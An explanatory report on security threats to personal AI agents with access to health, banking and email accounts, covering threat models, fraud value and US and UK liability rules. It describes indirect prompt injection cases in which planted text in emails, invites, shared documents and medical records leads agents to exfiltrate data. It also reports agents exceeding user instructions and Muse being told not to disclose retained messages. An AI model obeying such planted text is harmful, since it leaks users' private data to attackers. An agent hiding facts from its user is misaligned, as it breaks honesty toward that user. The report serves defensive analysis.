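# Security threats to personal AI agents that hold health, financial and messaging data

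## Personal AI agents and the terms of a threat model

A personal AI agent is an AI system that reads a person's accounts and acts in them on that person's behalf. It can read and answer email, book an appointment, follow up on a refund or watch an internet bill for a price rise, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta and OpenAI each released one to the public in September 2026. To be useful, such an agent needs access to mail, calendar, medical records, bank and shopping accounts, which people used to keep behind separate logins. Anyone who can influence the agent, or take over the account that controls it, may gain part of that access.

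The wider term "AI agent" has no settled meaning. A brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, loosely describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user (*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, 2026). Chu's definition in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) is stricter. It requires an agent to take in several kinds of input, track its state over many turns, make and carry out plans, and change its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents.

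### How a personal agent works

A personal AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. In a chatbot, the model only answers what the user types, and nothing outside the chat window changes. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) illustrates the difference with a coworker's email. A chatbot can help word a reply, while an agent can receive the email, work out an answer and send it.

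An agent's working cycle begins with a goal. The user usually supplies it, as a single task or a standing assignment, but a change in another app can also start the agent. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT*, a user can ask ChatGPT to monitor a Slack channel, and the conversation can then receive new messages from that channel and continue its work. OpenAI's agents, which the company calls dots, also look for useful things to do when nobody has given them a task.

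The agent then reads, mostly through connectors, which are links that let it read or act in another service. A connector typically relies on an API, an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another, and on an access token, a digital key that lets a program use an account without the password. Where no connector exists, the agent can open the website in a browser and sign in much as the user would. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, which announced an earlier product, describes both routes. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can now sign in to websites with the help of a password manager. The route affects security because a token can be limited to a narrow permission, such as only reading a calendar, whereas a signed-in browser can usually reach whatever the user could reach on that site.

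Next the agent decides what to do. The harness, a layer of software around the model, combines the goal, any stored notes and the retrieved material into one text and passes it to the model. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to search the mailbox. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating until the task is finished. The user's request and text from a stranger's email therefore reach the model in the same form. Models do not reliably keep the two apart, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. In this attack, an attacker places instructions in content the agent reads so that it follows them instead of the user.

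Some of the model's requests only fetch information. Others act on the world, such as by sending an email, submitting a form or making a payment. The harness adds an approval step to some of these actions, so the user must agree before they go ahead. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. The tester's agent noticed, prepared the invoice, and waited for permission to send it.

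Last, the agent stores notes for later. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and learns how its user likes to work. Something the agent read in March can therefore affect what it does in June. Chu emphasizes the difference between such an agent and a language model without memory. The model takes one input and gives one output, so a filter on each can cover it. An agent can do harm through a series of individually permitted actions, and text that an attacker planted may stay in its memory for weeks before it has any effect.

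### The agents available in December 2026

Meta released Muse on September 8, 2026, to adults in the United States. Each user gets a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud, that holds both the agent and the user's data. People message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for them. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) lists errands that early users gave it, including cancelling forgotten subscriptions, returning products, bargaining down an internet bill and sorting out unpaid parking tickets. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) identifies the underlying model as Muse Spark and mentions a second agent, Sentinel, that checks Muse's actions online. Websites can also limit what Muse does, as Amazon did when it blocked the agent and told Muse users that "unauthorized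 AI" breaks the terms of its site.

OpenAI launched dots on September 29, at first for its more expensive plans. On December 2, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that they were now available to subscribers to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus, and in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Each dot has its own cloud computer, which the user can open to see what it is doing, and with permission it can also work on the user's laptop. Users can reach their dot in ChatGPT, in the workplace services Slack and Teams, by voice and, in the United States, by text message. At launch, dots could connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins, OpenAI's name for packages that can combine connected apps with reusable instructions. By December 4 they could connect to more than 10,000, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT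 Plus* (Сизов, 2026).

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), dots became able to make purchases with a saved card, subject to the user's approval, on November 13. On November 19, OpenAI began extending its Health feature to dots, which lets them use the connected medical records of users in the United States. ChatGPT, the service these agents run on, can also connect to US bank accounts through Plaid, a company that links banks to other apps.

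Sizov lists Instinct and Muse among the popular assistants that dots were a response to, but does not describe Instinct's connectors or where it runs. Unlike Muse and dots, OpenClaw is open-source software that people run on their own computer or on a server they rent. It can reach whatever that machine and the accounts they link to it can reach. Neither Meta nor OpenAI hosts the workspace, so the owner takes on the work that a provider's security staff would otherwise do, such as installing updates and deciding which parts of the machine the agent may access. If the owner pairs OpenClaw with a commercial model, the text it reads still goes to the company that runs the model.

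### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a structured description of what needs protection, who might attack it, which entry points they could use, and what harm could result. Security engineers write one before choosing defences because a measure that stops one kind of attacker may do nothing against another.

Assets are the things worth protecting. A personal agent's obvious assets include messages, medical records and money, but others are easier to overlook. One is the ability to act in the user's name, since a clinic or a relative may trust an email from the user's real address more than a forged one. Another is the accuracy of the agent's memory, because the user will rely on it later. Adversaries are the people who might want these assets and have some way of trying to get them.

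Entry points are the places where text, speech or commands enter a system, and each new feature tends to add some. Since August, ChatGPT's desktop browser has been able to find and use tools that a website supplies, without the user setting up a connection. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that dots will soon have their own email addresses, so that people can copy them into conversations. Texting is more restricted, because OpenAI accepts texts to a dot only from its owner. How open email is as an entry point will depend on whose messages the agent acts on.

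A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parties that should not fully trust each other. The edge of the agent's own software is only one such boundary. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, written for businesses, lists several settings that together limit the data an agent can reach in practice: the permissions in the source system, the rights the user gave each app, the connectors and actions an administrator has switched on, and the way the agent signs in. A person at home has no administrator to make these choices, and the choices on offer may also be poor. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, who looked into hiring a human assistant and found few existing arrangements between full power to act, which is enough to defraud the employer, and too little power to be useful.

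The damage an attack can do depends heavily on those permissions. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a prompt injection may do little to an agent with narrow tools in a sealed-off environment, but the same injection may lead to exfiltration (the movement of private data to someone who should not have it) if the agent can reach many files and stored passwords.

Chu argues for describing threats by the component they target as well as by the type of attack. Tampering with a model's input and planting a false entry in its memory can both be called "adversarial inputs", but a designer has to stop them in different places. The same reasoning supports examining a personal agent's boundaries one at a time and identifying who is on the other side of each.

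### Who might attack, and when nobody has

The adversary who has to do the least is a stranger who can send the user a message. The stranger needs only an email address, and most people's addresses have circulated for years. Normally the stranger has to persuade the user to click or reply, but if an agent reads the mail, the stranger can target the agent instead, and the attack may not require any mistake by the user. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack.

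A dishonest website or service threatens agents that visit or use it. It might be a shop, a listing, or a plugin that does something besides its advertised job. The Frontier Model Forum treats a compromised tool as two dangers because it can run malicious code and can also put misleading text directly into the model's working context. Honest sites can also pass on dishonest text in reviews and comments written by others. In a milder case, a company negotiating a bill with Muse has good reason to find out how much the customer would pay.

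A thief who steals a user's password, access token or live session (the period during which a service treats a browser or program as signed in) can command the agent directly, without tricking the model. The agent carries out the commands because they appear to come from its user, and a filter that looks for planted instructions finds none. The thief can also reach more data than one stolen mailbox would hold, because the agent's account gives access to others. Patrick Wardle, who co-founded the Apple-security nonprofit Objective-See, advised people, for similar reasons, not to install Muse. He warned that the access Muse needs could let malicious software on a user's device hijack the person's "digital life".

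Partners, relatives, housemates and carers have advantages that strangers lack. They may know the phone's passcode, share a calendar or folder with the user, or sit beside an unlocked laptop. Some already have legitimate access to part of the data, such as a daughter who manages a parent's medical appointments. They often want information rather than money. Since October, ChatGPT has let users hide selected conversations behind a four-digit PIN. This may stop a curious visitor, but someone who has lived with the user for ten years could well guess the PIN.

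Another threat is an insider at the provider, meaning an employee or contractor who can reach the machines the agent runs on or the logs it leaves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has promised a version of Muse in which "even Meta can't access the information", which suggests that Meta can in the standard version. This category also includes the provider's suppliers, such as Linq, the outside company through which OpenAI sends and receives dots' text messages. In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, an analysis of OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent, Privacy International warned that companies holding such data, and the data itself, would become targets, and expected governments to seek access. A lawful demand differs from a rogue employee's access, but both obtain the data through the provider.

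One person can fit more than one of these categories. A former partner who still knows the password is both someone close to the user and someone with a stolen credential.

An agent can also cause the same losses when nobody has attacked it. It may misread a vague request, carry an early error through a long task, or fulfil the request in a way the user never intended. The Frontier Model Forum's brief initially groups such errors with prompt injection as misaligned actions, and only later separates accidental harm from attack. The separation is worth keeping because the two call for different defences and tests. Tight permissions and approval steps help in both cases by limiting what the agent can do, but searching incoming text for hostile instructions helps only against attacks. Similarly, an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve their stated goal, does not measure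 how often an agent oversteps by itself.

### The three-account user

A hypothetical user in the United States has an agent that runs in its provider's cloud and has access to three accounts: an email inbox, a patient portal (the website where a clinic posts results and answers questions) and a bank account. Such access is ordinary as of December 2026. The agent may read all three accounts without asking and send routine emails and portal messages unprompted, but it may pay a bill only after an approval step. It keeps notes between tasks and searches the web.

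The table names each boundary in this arrangement and the people who can put something across it.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Who can write or act there |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox to agent | Messages and attachments, including notices from the clinic and the bank | Anyone who has the address |
| Patient portal to agent | Results, diagnoses, letters, appointment messages | Clinic staff, laboratories, the user, and any relative with access to the record |
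| Bank account to agent | Balances and transactions | The bank; merchants, through the name on a charge; people who send the user money, through the payment note |
| Web to agent | Pages and search results | Site owners, and visitors who leave reviews or comments |
| User to agent | Goals, corrections, approvals | The user, and anyone holding the user's unlocked phone or password |
| Agent to its own memory | Notes for later tasks | The agent, drawing on all of the sources above; the user |
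| Agent to the outside | Emails, portal messages, payments | The agent, with the user's approval for payments |
| Provider to workspace | Stored data, logs, software updates | The provider's staff and suppliers; other customers, if separation between accounts fails |

The three accounts differ in how easily an outsider can put text into them. Anyone can write to the inbox for free. To add text to the bank record, an outsider has to charge the user or send money, and the text must fit in a short field. The portal is harder still to write to, although a clinic may import documents from elsewhere. Before the agent arrived, these differences protected the user because a hostile email had no route from the inbox to the medical record. Now one program reads all three accounts into a single working context, so an email from someone with no access to the portal reaches an agent that has it.

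A Frontier Model Forum brief describes the basic attack on an email agent. The attack requires an agent that reads mail from unknown senders, can see private messages, and can send mail out. Hidden instructions in an incoming email then lead the agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. The brief suggests limiting one of these abilities, by having the agent process mail only from trusted senders, giving it access to less of the inbox, or allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. The three-account user's agent has all three abilities, and could leak test results and bank balances as well as messages. The approval step on payments would not prevent this, because the attack involves no payment. Each remedy also makes the agent less useful; for example, an agent that ignores unknown senders will miss the first email from a new specialist's office.

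Default settings influence how much of this happens without the user noticing. Since September 14, ChatGPT's default for new health connections has let it use the connected information whenever relevant without asking each time. It still asks before sensitive actions, such as emailing the data to someone else. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70 percent of Health users had already chosen to skip the repeated requests. With settings like these, data can usually pass from the portal to the agent without a new approval, so much of the protection has to come when information leaves the agent.

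The other adversaries would use other points of entry. A thief with the user's password can give the agent orders directly, such as asking for a summary of all three accounts. A relative with the unlocked phone can do the same in a minute, and may be interested in a single diagnosis. An employee of the provider doesn't need to use the agent if they can read the stored data or the logs. The user can also lose money when nobody is attacking and the payee is honest. If told to "take care of the hospital bill", the agent may find the bill in the inbox, match it to a visit in the portal, and ask for approval to pay $900 that the insurer should have covered, and the user may approve the payment without looking closely.

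## What health, financial and message data are worth to an attacker

An attacker who gains access to an agent connected to a user's health, bank and email accounts might obtain a diagnosis, a bank balance or ten years of email. Unlike stolen money, which a bank can sometimes return, a test result can't be made private again once a stranger has read it. If the agent can also act for the user, the user may lose money or a hospital appointment.

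### Health records

An attacker who can only read a medical record can still do most of the harm it makes possible. The record may show a pregnancy, an addiction or a psychiatric diagnosis that an employer, a former partner or the other side in a custody dispute would want to know about. Strangers can use the same information for blackmail. In 2020 a thief who had copied therapy notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, posted some of them online and then emailed individual patients to demand money for keeping theirs private. Patients who paid had no guarantee of privacy, because the thief still had the file. Medical records often contain insurance details too, which a fraudster can use to get treatment or bill an insurer in the patient's name.

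Someone in control of the agent may also be able to pose as the patient in a patient portal and message the clinic, request a repeat prescription, cancel an appointment or change a phone number. The patient can rebook an appointment, though the delay may matter to a person waiting for a biopsy. False information is harder to remove once a doctor has copied it into the record and other clinics have received it. US patients have a right to ask for a correction, but the clinic can refuse if it believes the record is accurate.

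The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds only certain holders of health data, namely health plans, clearinghouses that process claims, care providers who handle billing and similar transactions electronically, and companies that work with patient data on their behalf. It covers a contractor that runs a hospital's patient portal, but usually not an app that a patient chooses herself. If she asks her clinic to send her records to that app, the clinic must generally do so, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces HIPAA, has told clinics that they are not responsible for what the app's company does next. The three-account user's blood test thus has HIPAA protection in the portal and normally loses it in the agent's workspace. Even where HIPAA applies, patients can't sue under it and can only complain to the department.

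The Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule covers part of this gap. It applies to companies outside HIPAA that offer a "personal health record", an electronic record that can draw health information from multiple sources and is managed, shared and controlled by or primarily for the individual. Amendments in 2024 clarified that many health apps qualify, and that a breach includes a company's own unauthorized disclosure as well as a theft. The company must notify the people affected without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the company must notify the commission at the same time.

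An agent feature that gathers records from two clinics and a fitness tracker seems to fit this definition. It is less clear whether an agent that only finds a clinic's letter among thousands of emails does, because its provider could argue that a mailbox is not a health record. The rule entitles patients only to a warning, not to compensation. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers consumer health data outside HIPAA and lets people sue over violations.

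### Bank and payment data

A fraudster who can read a bank account can work out whom to target and how much to ask for, and doesn't need an agent with payment rights if the customer can be persuaded to pay. Balances show what the customer could pay, and regular deposits show when. A caller who knows about yesterday's purchase also sounds more like the bank. In 2024 US consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud, 25 percent more than the year before, according to Federal Trade Commission figures in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Investment scams made up $5.7 billion of that. The FBI counted more than $16.6 billion in total losses, much of it from impersonation and from scams in which customers approved the payments themselves.

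A transaction list can also reveal things that have little to do with money, such as therapy visits, church donations or the town where someone has started spending weekends. After a leak, the bank can issue a new account number but can't make the transaction history private again.

An attacker who can act through the agent may be able to send transfers or buy goods with a saved card. Whether the customer can recover the money depends largely on how it was sent. A cardholder can dispute a purchase through the card issuer. An instant transfer arrives in seconds, and the recipient may have moved the money on by the time the customer notices, in which case the sending bank can do little more than ask for it back. Refunds can also take long enough that the customer misses a rent payment. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, a bank normally has ten business days to investigate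 an error, or up to 45 days if it credits the account in the meantime.

### Messages

An inbox is an archive, though its owner rarely thinks of it as one. It may hold tax returns, passport scans, old arguments and a lawyer's advice, along with notices that repeat some of the information in the owner's clinic and bank accounts. An attacker who reads the inbox once may gain more than they would from a connector to either of those accounts.

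If the agent can send email, the attacker can write from the user's real address, for example to ask a friend for a loan or to give an employer new bank details for the next salary payment. A later correction from the user won't recover money the friend has already sent. The attacker may also be able to delete replies and security warnings, so that people take longer to notice.

The US Stored Communications Act makes it a crime to access an email service without authorization, and victims can sue the intruder. That helps little if the intruder is anonymous or abroad, and the act does not require email providers to compensate customers whose mail a stranger has read.

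### Why combined access is worse

Other services check a customer's identity by emailing a link to reset a forgotten password, and some may send a one-time code by email or text when the customer signs in from a new device. An attacker who can read these messages may therefore be able to get into accounts that the user never connected to the agent. The three-account user might let the agent only view bank balances, yet an attacker who could read the inbox might reset the bank password and sign in directly, with the user's full rights. Banks usually ask for more proof than an emailed link, but that proof may be a code sent by text, a date of birth or the amount of a recent payment, and an agent with broad access could hold all of them.

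Requiring both a password and a code makes a login safer because a thief is unlikely to obtain both. But if one agent can fill in the password and read the code, a thief who controls the agent has both. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's digital identity guidelines for federal systems prohibit sending these codes by email, because reading an email does not prove possession of a particular device.

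Combined data also make fraud more convincing. A fraudster who knows the date of a patient's operation, their insurer and their current account balance can send a fake hospital bill when the patient is expecting a real one, for an amount the patient can pay. The same details would help a fraudster deceive the patient by phone, with or without a cloned voice.

An agent may already have organized this material. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed Muse's internal instructions and found that the agent infers goals its users "have not said out loud" and tracks which prompts work on them. One example describes a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 PM. Meta uses this information to make Muse more helpful. A thief who obtained the files would need to do much less research on the user, though TIME did not report that any outsider had obtained them.

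An attacker who controls the inbox can also affect whether a customer gets a refund for a stolen payment. The time limits for reporting the theft depend partly on when the bank sent a statement, and deleting that statement and the bank's alerts can leave the customer unaware that those limits have started to run.

### People who never agreed

People other than the user write much of what an agent reads. A friend who emails about a divorce has chosen to tell the user, but may not know that software will read the message and keep notes on it. The friend can't change the agent's settings or withdraw a permission they never gave.

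Within a month of the release of Meta's AI agent Muse, the AI safety researcher Karan Joshi extracted its internal prompts and shared them with *Wired*. One instruction told Muse to maintain a "page for every person in the user's life", according to a summary of *Wired*'s report in *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (Wilkins, 2026). TIME found that Muse updates these pages every hour from chats, messages and emails it has read, and that they record how people met, what they disagree about, and the "tensions and alliances" in a social group. Muse also keeps pages on people who do not use it. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) notes that these people cannot opt out.

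Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. A spokesperson said that Muse remembers what matters to its users, "including information about others that you choose to share", and that users can tell it to forget specific things. This leaves the choice with the user. Even after a user tells Muse to forget something, the original message may remain in the chat, and Muse is instructed not to mention this. Meta also says that it does not share the data with its advertising system or with other users' agents, although Muse does pass on lessons after removing names and other identifying details.

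An attacker could use such pages as a list of further victims, with notes on who trusts whom. If the user's email mentions a sister's illness, her information could be exposed as irreversibly as the user's own. She may also never hear about it, since the company would first have to find her in someone else's account.

A friend whose messages are in the user's data has a weak legal position in the United States. The Stored Communications Act lets users of a mail service authorize access to messages meant for them, and lets a provider disclose a message with the consent of either the sender or the recipient. The user's consent is therefore often enough under that act, though some states have stricter rules on intercepting conversations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects her more. It exempts what individuals do for purely personal purposes, but not the companies that supply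 the means. A friend in the EU could ask OpenAI what a user's dot holds about her and request its deletion, provided the company can identify her in the user's files.

### Who bears a lost payment

Money has the most detailed protection of the three, but agents have made it hard to tell where that protection ends. Regulation E limits a US customer's liability for an unauthorized transfer to $50 if the customer tells the bank within two business days of learning that a card or other means of access was lost or stolen. After that, the limit can rise to $500. A customer who fails to report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the statement showing it can be liable for all later losses that a prompt report would have prevented. The bank can charge the customer up to the $50 or $500 limit only if the customer had accepted the means of access. BankersOnline's *bank responsibility online banking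 fraud* discusses a bank that opened online access for an impostor, and concludes that the bank could not charge the real customer those amounts.

These limits protect the customer only if the transfer was unauthorized. Under the rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, someone other than the consumer must have started the transfer "without actual authority", and the consumer must have received no benefit. The rule excludes transfers made by someone the consumer gave the "access device" to, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) version defines an access device as "a card, code, or other means of access", which is broad enough to include a password.

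Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a customer who lets a relative or co-worker make transfers bears the whole loss if that person exceeds the permission, until the bank is told to stop the transfers. If the same reasoning holds for agents, a user whose agent misreads an instruction and pays too much has no claim on the bank under the regulation. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, describes sharing a password as a transfer of liability under Regulation E.

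An attack is harder to classify. Suppose hidden instructions in an email cause the agent to pay a criminal. Regulation E counts people and organizations as "persons", so the software cannot be the person who started the transfer. If that person is the agent's provider, the customer may bear the loss for having furnished the access. If it is the criminal, the transfer seems unauthorized, because the customer never gave the criminal access and the commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized when someone obtained the means of access by fraud. This second reading suits the purpose of the rule better, but a bank could reply that the criminal never had the password and that its systems recorded only a valid login by the agent the customer chose.

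Evidence would be a problem in either case. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorized. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. But the best record of the customer's instructions is probably the conversation with the agent, which the AI company holds.

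Some banks have started to specify in their contracts who is responsible for what a customer's AI agent does. Wells Fargo told customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* that from November 24, 2026, it may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a clause in the agreement under which an agent's transactions count as authorized by the customer "without further verification". Citibank's new terms make customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) observes that several banks are tightening their terms while building their own AI assistants, and *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that some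 banks now detect and remove outside agents.

Such terms may have limited force. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act voids any agreement in which a consumer waives the rights it grants, so a bank cannot simply contract out of the $50 limit. It can argue that its terms only record the authority the customer gave the agent. It is unclear whether a clause covering a hacked agent records authority or waives a right, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect questions of this kind to reach the courts. California is already examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

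The word "agent" may mislead customers, because a human agent with authority over someone's money generally owes that person loyalty. EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, by a lawyer at the privacy group, warns against assuming that an AI agent has any such duty. Under the banks' terms, customers would be responsible for the software as if they had appointed a representative, but it would not owe them a representative's duties. The AI company could conceivably share the liability. Under the Federal Reserve's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E*, a transfer service that does not hold the customer's account takes on duties of its own if it issues the means of access and has no agreement with the bank. A service whose agent only uses the customer's existing password would probably not take on these duties.

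The United Kingdom protects customers who are tricked into making a payment themselves, a case that Regulation E mostly leaves out. Under rules that took effect on October 7, 2024, payment firms must reimburse these victims up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost. A firm may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer fell for the scam because they were vulnerable. The rules cover bank transfers within the UK, but not card payments or transfers abroad.

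| What happened | United States, under Regulation E | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| A thief signs in with a stolen bank password and sends money | Customer's loss limited to $50 or $500 if reported in time | Bank refunds the payment, and the customer may bear up to £35 |
| A fraudster persuades the user to send money | Usually the customer's loss | Reimbursement up to £85,000, with exceptions |
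| The agent exceeds its instructions, with no fraud | Probably the customer's loss until the bank is told to stop | Scam rules do not apply; the result depends on what the customer consented to |
| Hidden instructions make the agent pay a criminal | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The UK scam rules were written for cases where a fraudster deceives a person, and it is unclear whether they apply when only the agent was deceived. If the payment instead counts as unauthorized, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 require a prompt refund unless the customer was grossly negligent in protecting the login details. A bank might argue that giving an agent the password was negligent. That argument would be weaker if the customer had connected the agent through a regulated open-banking service, because the customer then signs in with the bank and does not have to give the agent a password.

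## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An attacker may be able to get a user's bank statements without a password if the user's agent reads something the attacker wrote. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a user asks an agent to respond to the emails that came in overnight. One email is from an attacker, and its false claims lead the model to search the mailbox for bank statements and send them to the attacker. Neither step would look unusual, because the user had given the agent access to the mailbox and asked it to write replies.

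Hiding instructions in what an agent reads is called indirect prompt injection. The user is usually the victim, whereas in direct prompt injection the user supplies the hostile instructions.

### From a stranger's text to the agent's action

*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a user asking an agent to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended in a recent email. Before the user makes this request, an outsider can set up an attack by sending the user an email that contains instructions for the agent. The outsider doesn't need to control the mailbox. In the public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attackers controlled only a fixed portion of one source, such as an email, a file or a web page.

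The agent then searches the mailbox for Bob's recommendation, and the search returns the outsider's email too. This step depends partly on luck, since the email can't affect the agent unless a search returns it. An agent that reads all new mail, as in OpenAI's example, will read the outsider's email whatever it searches for.

The harness adds both emails to the text containing the user's request and passes it all to the model. If the model follows the outsider's instructions, it requests a tool that the user's task does not need, or misuses one that it does. According to Geambasu and colleagues, the agent might forward the inbox, book a different property, or send out personal data under the guise of clarifying the request. The harness receives only a tool request in the same form as any other.

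*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the underlying fault as a mismatch of authority. Text from an outsider influences what the agent does, even though the outsider has no right to direct it.

The model may ignore the planted instructions. The same instructions can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, because a model's output is usually somewhat random. An attacker who can send email for free may accept a low success rate.

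### Why models do not reliably separate instructions from data

A language model receives instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the model therefore has no internal distinction between data and instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the weakness to the applications built on these models, which combine the developer's instructions with other people's text and have no reliable way to keep the two separate.

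Developers can mark an email as untrusted and train the model to give the user's request priority. OpenAI calls its research on this approach Instruction Hierarchy. The training makes the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but the model can still follow one, and OpenAI still calls resistance to these attacks a "hard, open problem".

Personal agents also can't ignore every request in the material they read. Bob's email contains the dates and the link that the agent needs for the booking. A clinic's letter may tell a patient to stop eating the night before a blood test, and a good agent would put that in the calendar. If an email asks for the patient's insurance number, the wording alone may not show whether the clinic or a thief sent it. Whether the agent should comply depends on who wrote the email and what the user wants, and the model has to infer both from text.

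Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving databases commands. A badly built website inserts whatever a visitor types into a search box directly into an SQL command, so a visitor who types SQL can make the database run it. In both attacks, a program treats outside data as an instruction. One harmless-looking field on a web page may let an attacker read or change an entire database, just as one email may give an attacker access to a whole mailbox.

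Website developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly. He also warns against filters that look for known hostile phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

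He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using its authority for the outsider's benefit. On this view, designers should assume that outsiders will sometimes mislead the model, and limit what it can do when that happens.

Geambasu and colleagues are more optimistic about the historical parallel. They point out that disciplined software engineering brought the frequent crashes and SQL injection attacks of two decades ago under control, and they want agents tested similarly. Under their proposal, agents would mostly choose from a store of tested workflows, each with firm limits, so security wouldn't depend on the model always recognizing an attack either. In their redesign of the Airbnb task, a misled model could at worst show a booking link in the wrong place, and the user would still decide whether to click it.

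### Sources an outsider can write to

Researchers have demonstrated attacks through most of the sources that a personal agent reads, although not always on a personal agent.

| Source | What the outsider needs | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The user's address | Demonstrated on ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot |
| Calendar invitation | The user's address | Demonstrated on Google's Gemini |
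| Web page | A site, or permission to post on someone else's | Demonstrated on ChatGPT |
| Shared document | A way to share a file with the user | Demonstrated on ChatGPT |
| Payment description | The user's account details and a small sum | Demonstrated on a bank's own assistant |
| Health record | A document or image that the clinic imports, or access to the clinic's systems | Demonstrated on test systems; inferred for a patient portal linked to a personal agent |

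OpenAI's inbox example and a similar one in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* are illustrations, but researchers have demonstrated real attacks through email. One is ShadowLeak, which targeted ChatGPT's research agent. Paubox, an email security company, describes it as a zero-click theft of Gmail data.

A stranger who knows a user's address can send them a calendar invitation, just as they can send an email. In 2025 Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed in *Invitation Is All You Need* that text in an invitation could make Gemini operate devices in the user's home when the user asked it about upcoming events.

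An attacker who hides instructions in a web page usually can't choose the victim, but can reach anyone whose agent visits the page. OpenAI gives the example of an apartment listing whose hidden text leads an agent to recommend the apartment regardless of what the user asked for. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen many attackers adopt prompt injection. By April 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* could study instructions that people had planted on real web pages.

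An agent may read a shared document that the user has never opened. In August 2025 the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT's connectors, which OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025) recorded among AI incidents and hazards. The attacker only had to give the victim access to a Google document containing instructions in invisible text. According to The Decoder, if the victim then asked ChatGPT to summarize a recent meeting, ChatGPT could find the document and follow the instructions to retrieve private data from the victim's Google Drive.

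### Documents that enter a health record

Clinics import documents such as referral letters, test results and scans. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that an imported note could contain instructions for a model that later reads the record. They infer this from attacks on web pages and emails and do not report a case.

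Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested hidden instructions on a working medical application that uses language models to write reports about hospital visits. Using synthetic patient records, Kearns put instructions in the free-text fields of a visit record and, in separate trials, in notes attached to reference X-rays that the application retrieves for comparison. A real attacker might write to the text fields through a stolen staff account or another system that feeds the record. Attacks through the text fields succeeded in 42 of 100 trials across five models, and those through the X-ray notes in 31 of 100.

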